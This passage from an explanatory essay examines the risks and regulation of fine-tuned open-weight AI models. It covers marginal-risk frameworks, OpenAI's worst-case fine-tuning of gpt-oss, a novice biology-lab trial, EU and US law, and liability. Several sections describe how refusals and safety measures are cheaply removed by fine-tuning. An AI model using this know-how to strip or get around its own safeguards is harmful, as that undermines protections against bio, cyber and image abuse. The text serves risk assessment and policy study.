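Here $N$ is the number of users, $s$ the share who try to harm someone, $\Delta p$ the increase in their chance of success because of the model, and $D$ the average damage per success. With a million users, if one in 10,000 tries to cause harm and the model raises the chance of success by one percentage point, it leads to one extra success. If one in 100 tries and the increase is ten points, it leads to 1,000. The three censuses don't provide the data needed to distinguish these cases.

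To isolate the effect of LoRA, $\Delta p$ would have to measure the increase over what the same person could have done with an edited model, a closed chatbot or a search engine. That increase may be close to zero for someone who wants a phishing email and much larger for someone who wants sexual images of a former classmate.

The small number of confirmed cases doesn't show that misuse is rare, because no company keeps a record of what people ask these models at home. Someone who receives a convincing scam email can't tell whether an uncensored model, an ordinary chatbot or a person wrote it. Police might find out only if they found the sender and examined the sender's computer.

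## Official risk assessments and legal duties

Nobody can count the harm that altered models do on home computers, so developers and governments try to estimate the danger before a model comes out. Their usual measure is marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define this as the amount by which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow:

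$$\text{marginal risk} = R_{\text{with release}} - R_{\text{without release}}$$

Kapoor and colleagues break a risk assessment into six steps. The assessor names the threat and the people likely to carry it out, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily the defences could adapt, and states what remains uncertain. When they checked seven earlier studies against these steps, six were incomplete. Those six could still be right, but on their own they didn't show that open models had increased the risk.

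In the first of their two worked examples, the researchers judged the marginal risk of using language models to find software flaws to be low, because attackers have long had automated tools for this and defenders can use the models too. In the second, they judged the marginal risk of sexual images of real people to be considerable. Photo editing software could already produce such images, but a fine-tuned model lets someone with no skill make them of a chosen person, often on a phone or laptop. The later counts of image adapters support the second judgement.

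### The argument over marginal risk

Withholding a new model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already available, and it deprives people who have harmless uses for it. Comparing a model with what is already available also prevents false alarms, such as treating an accurate description of a dangerous virus as a new risk when an encyclopedia contains the same description.

The main objection is that every release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose each new model increases an attacker's chance of success by 3% relative to the best model already available. Each developer could fairly call its own contribution small, but after 20 releases the chance would be $1.03^{20} \approx 1.8$ times its original level. Tse and colleagues warn about this build-up and advise developers to review the total periodically.

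*Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. This warning is fair for models that are improving quickly, but taken alone it could justify restricting almost anything, because no period without a disaster would count as evidence of safety.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover threats nobody has thought of. Several of the 25 researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but their finding on sexual images shows that the method doesn't always favour release. The method works best for judging a single release, when used alongside a fixed limit on total risk.

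### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while largely preserving its general ability. They then trained one version to do well at biology using a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles like those in security competitions.

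The comparison models were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to represent what a skilled attacker could get out of it. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

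The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed a simulated attack on a computer network without hints.

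Refusals can hide much of what a model is able to do. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version exceeded the human experts' score of about 20%. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group nevertheless concluded that the altered versions had not reached "High" in biology, chemistry or hacking, and OpenAI released the model.

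Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, which could probably do more than their scores suggest, so the comparison may overstate what gpt-oss added. But the researchers used small training sets and simple software tools, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Most of the questions were also harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. OpenAI was testing its own product, but Wallace and colleagues describe these limits openly and say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

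The imagined attacker had far more money than a hobbyist, but much of the danger may not have depended on that money. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. Removing refusals is cheap, and anyone can connect a model to a search tool, though training it to search well takes more work. With 4-bit weights, gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60 GB, so it fits on rented hardware but not on a gaming card.

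### Assessments of newer models

A year later, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared the company's first open-weight model, Beam, with a baseline of twelve others, including gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Beam has 501 billion weights, so it would take about 259 GB even at 4.13 bits per weight.

Reflection AI rated Beam's risk "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. It defines this rating as adding no material threat compared with similar open-weight models. The rating may well be correct, but the baseline shifts as new models are released, and another developer can soon include Beam in its own comparison. Reflection AI also reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures describe the released model and are a poor guide to how altered copies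 will behave.

Tse and colleagues argue that developers should fine-tune open-weight models for harm and then test them, and should set lower danger thresholds for them than for closed models. They divide possible attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers with LoRA and a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of a model developer. The groups can help one another. A professional team can strip the safeguards from a model that a hobbyist couldn't train, and ordinary users can then download the result. Assessing only what each group could do alone will underestimate the risk.

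Their framework recommends full release for models with acceptable risk, staged or restricted release for models with intermediate risk, and no release for models above a red line. Z.AI, which helped write it, used a staged approach for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI broadened access, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gives defenders time to prepare before the weights become public.

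Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that fine-tuning an open-weight model on harmless-looking chemistry data can increase its dangerous knowledge, so checking for obviously dangerous training data isn't enough either.

### A laboratory trial with novices

High scores on biology questions don't show that someone could carry out the work in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical performance in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a study of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

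The first group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available before the end. All were closed models, and none had been fine-tuned for the tasks.

Only four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The models may have helped with growing cells, which 68.8% of people with them managed compared with 55.3% of people without, but the gap could be chance. People with language models also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

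The trial's design assumed that about 19% of participants would succeed without language models and 40% with them, far more than actually did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from those models for those users, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Of those with language models, 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, so more skilled users might have gained more.

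The results were quite different for work done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Much laboratory work depends on handling equipment and judging by eye, which may explain part of the difference. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial compared language models with the internet, so it also can't show how much an altered open-weight model adds to a closed one.

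### How quickly assessments go out of date

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its index, which combines many tests into one score, was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a wider gap in hacking, of six to seven months.

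If the four-month figure applied to the newest models in the novice trial, open-weight models of similar general ability would have appeared around the end of 2025, before Hong and colleagues published their results. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 is even older. The trial and the comparison are still useful evidence of what the tested models could do, but neither shows that today's open-weight models are safe.

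A short lag also limits the value of safeguards on closed models. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the protections on new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Those protections included real-time monitoring, which no company can apply to a downloaded copy. Developers of open-weight models may therefore have only a few months to find a substitute before their own models reach the same level. However, Epoch AI's index measures general ability, so the lag in biology could be shorter or longer.

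Official advice has changed as models have become more capable. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. Its conclusion was reasonable given the evidence then, but it concerned much weaker models than today's.

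The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats highly motivated attackers as a greater concern, and they may also use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Tse and colleagues note that the same assessment accepts that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. They also cite the 2026 Singapore Consensus (research priorities agreed by an international group of experts) and a preliminary report from a United Nations scientific panel, which both call for urgent work on the risks while keeping the benefits of openness. None of these documents places a duty on someone who trains an adapter at home.

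### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider. Tse and colleagues describe the test as whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission gave an approximate threshold, which a modification meets if it uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

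The sum is easy to do for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, since each of the three multiplications counted earlier comes with an addition. The original training therefore took about

$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (1.5\times10^{13}) = 7.2\times10^{23}$$

operations, and one third of that is $2.4\times10^{23}$. Full fine-tuning on ten million tokens takes

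$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times 10^{7} = 4.8\times10^{17}$$

operations, which is 500,000 times below the line. LoRA needs about a third less arithmetic, so it falls even further below.

A hobbyist would have to train this model on five trillion tokens to reach the threshold. At the speed Makazhan reported for his laptop, that would take more than 1,300 years. If modifiers can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the guidelines set a fixed threshold of one third of $10^{23}$ operations for ordinary general-purpose models. The ten-million-token run is still about 70,000 times smaller than that.

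The threshold spares people like the bakery's owner the Act's paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of danger. Lermen and colleagues removed almost all refusals from a much larger model for less than 200 dollars, and a similar change to an 8-billion-weight model would also fall far below the threshold. The Commission's figure is only indicative, so regulators could in principle consider what a modification does, but they would first have to know about it.

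The Act has separate rules for finished AI systems. If the bakery is in the EU and its model writes to customers without anyone checking the replies, the owner may have to tell them they are dealing with AI. This duty depends on how she uses the model, regardless of how much she trained it.

### Licences and laws for large developers

A model's licence applies to everyone who downloads the model, however little they change it. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allows fine-tuning and most commercial use, but requires anyone who distributes a modified model to include the licence, display "Built with Llama" and put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. It also forbids harmful uses, such as developing weapons. Since Llama 3.2, Meta's policy has forbidden users from deliberately removing safety measures.

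OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences let people alter a model for any purpose, provided they keep the required notices. Removing either model's refusals therefore doesn't break its licence, though using the altered model to commit fraud is still a crime.

Restrictive licences are hard to enforce. The developer has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and decide that a lawsuit is worth the cost. Courts have also not settled whether copyright protects model weights. Kapoor and colleagues observe that malicious users can ignore the terms. Companies have more reason to comply because they have money and a reputation to lose.

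US state laws on advanced AI cover far fewer people. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 8B and a hobbyist's fine-tuning of it together use less than 1% of that amount. The Act's heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets large developers.

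These laws could affect home users indirectly, by changing what large companies test before they release weights, but they don't prevent anyone from altering a model after release.

### Laws on abusive images

Laws on sexual images apply to individuals because they cover what a person makes or shares, regardless of model size. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, it has required websites that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act also covers threats to publish, but not every image that someone makes and keeps. In England and Wales, a law passed in 2025 also makes it an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent.

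The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 to ban AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. It should work best against companies that sell "undressing" apps and against services that fail to prevent this use. The Act's duties for users of AI systems generally don't cover people acting for purely personal reasons, so national criminal law is more likely to reach someone who makes the images at home. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make publishing such images a crime.

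An adapter contains no images, so a law on images may not cover someone who only trains and shares the adapter. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in 2025, addressed this for images of child sexual abuse with an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model optimised to produce them. Under a rule like this, police don't have to prove that a particular adapter produced a particular image.

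Kapoor and colleagues think it is generally not feasible to stop general-purpose image models from spreading, because running them takes so little computing power. But they consider it feasible and justified to act against the distribution of models tailored for abuse. An adapter trained on one person's face is much easier to identify as a problem than a general-purpose model.

### Responsibility for an altered model

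No single rule determines who is responsible when an altered model causes harm. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the division of responsibility between developers and users was unclear, and Tse and colleagues still describe it as unsettled. A person who uses a model to commit a crime is responsible for that crime, but it is less clear what the original developer, the person who removed the model's refusals and the website that hosted the copy each owe the victim.

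A business can't usually avoid responsibility by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on the airline's website had given a passenger wrong information about a discount. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. If the bakery's model outputs a refund offer or a claim that a cake contains no nuts, the owner should expect to be held responsible for it, even if the base model came from Meta.

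The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it can count as its manufacturer. A company that sells an altered model could therefore be liable if a defect injures someone. The rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gives away an adapter would probably not be liable under them. Other national laws might still apply.

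Enforcement is much weaker against someone who trains a model at home and shares nothing. The original developer can't see the training, and inspectors are unlikely to ask for the adapter. Tse and colleagues therefore see the websites that distribute models as one of the main remaining places to control access. Payment companies and the services where people post the results can also act by identifying and closing accounts.

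In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors accused a Wisconsin man of using an open image model to make obscene pictures of children. Investigators had found him after Instagram reported images from his account. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the charge of possessing the pictures, relying on an older Supreme Court decision that protects private possession of obscene material at home. The judge let the charges of producing the pictures and sending them to a minor go ahead, and the government appealed the dismissal.
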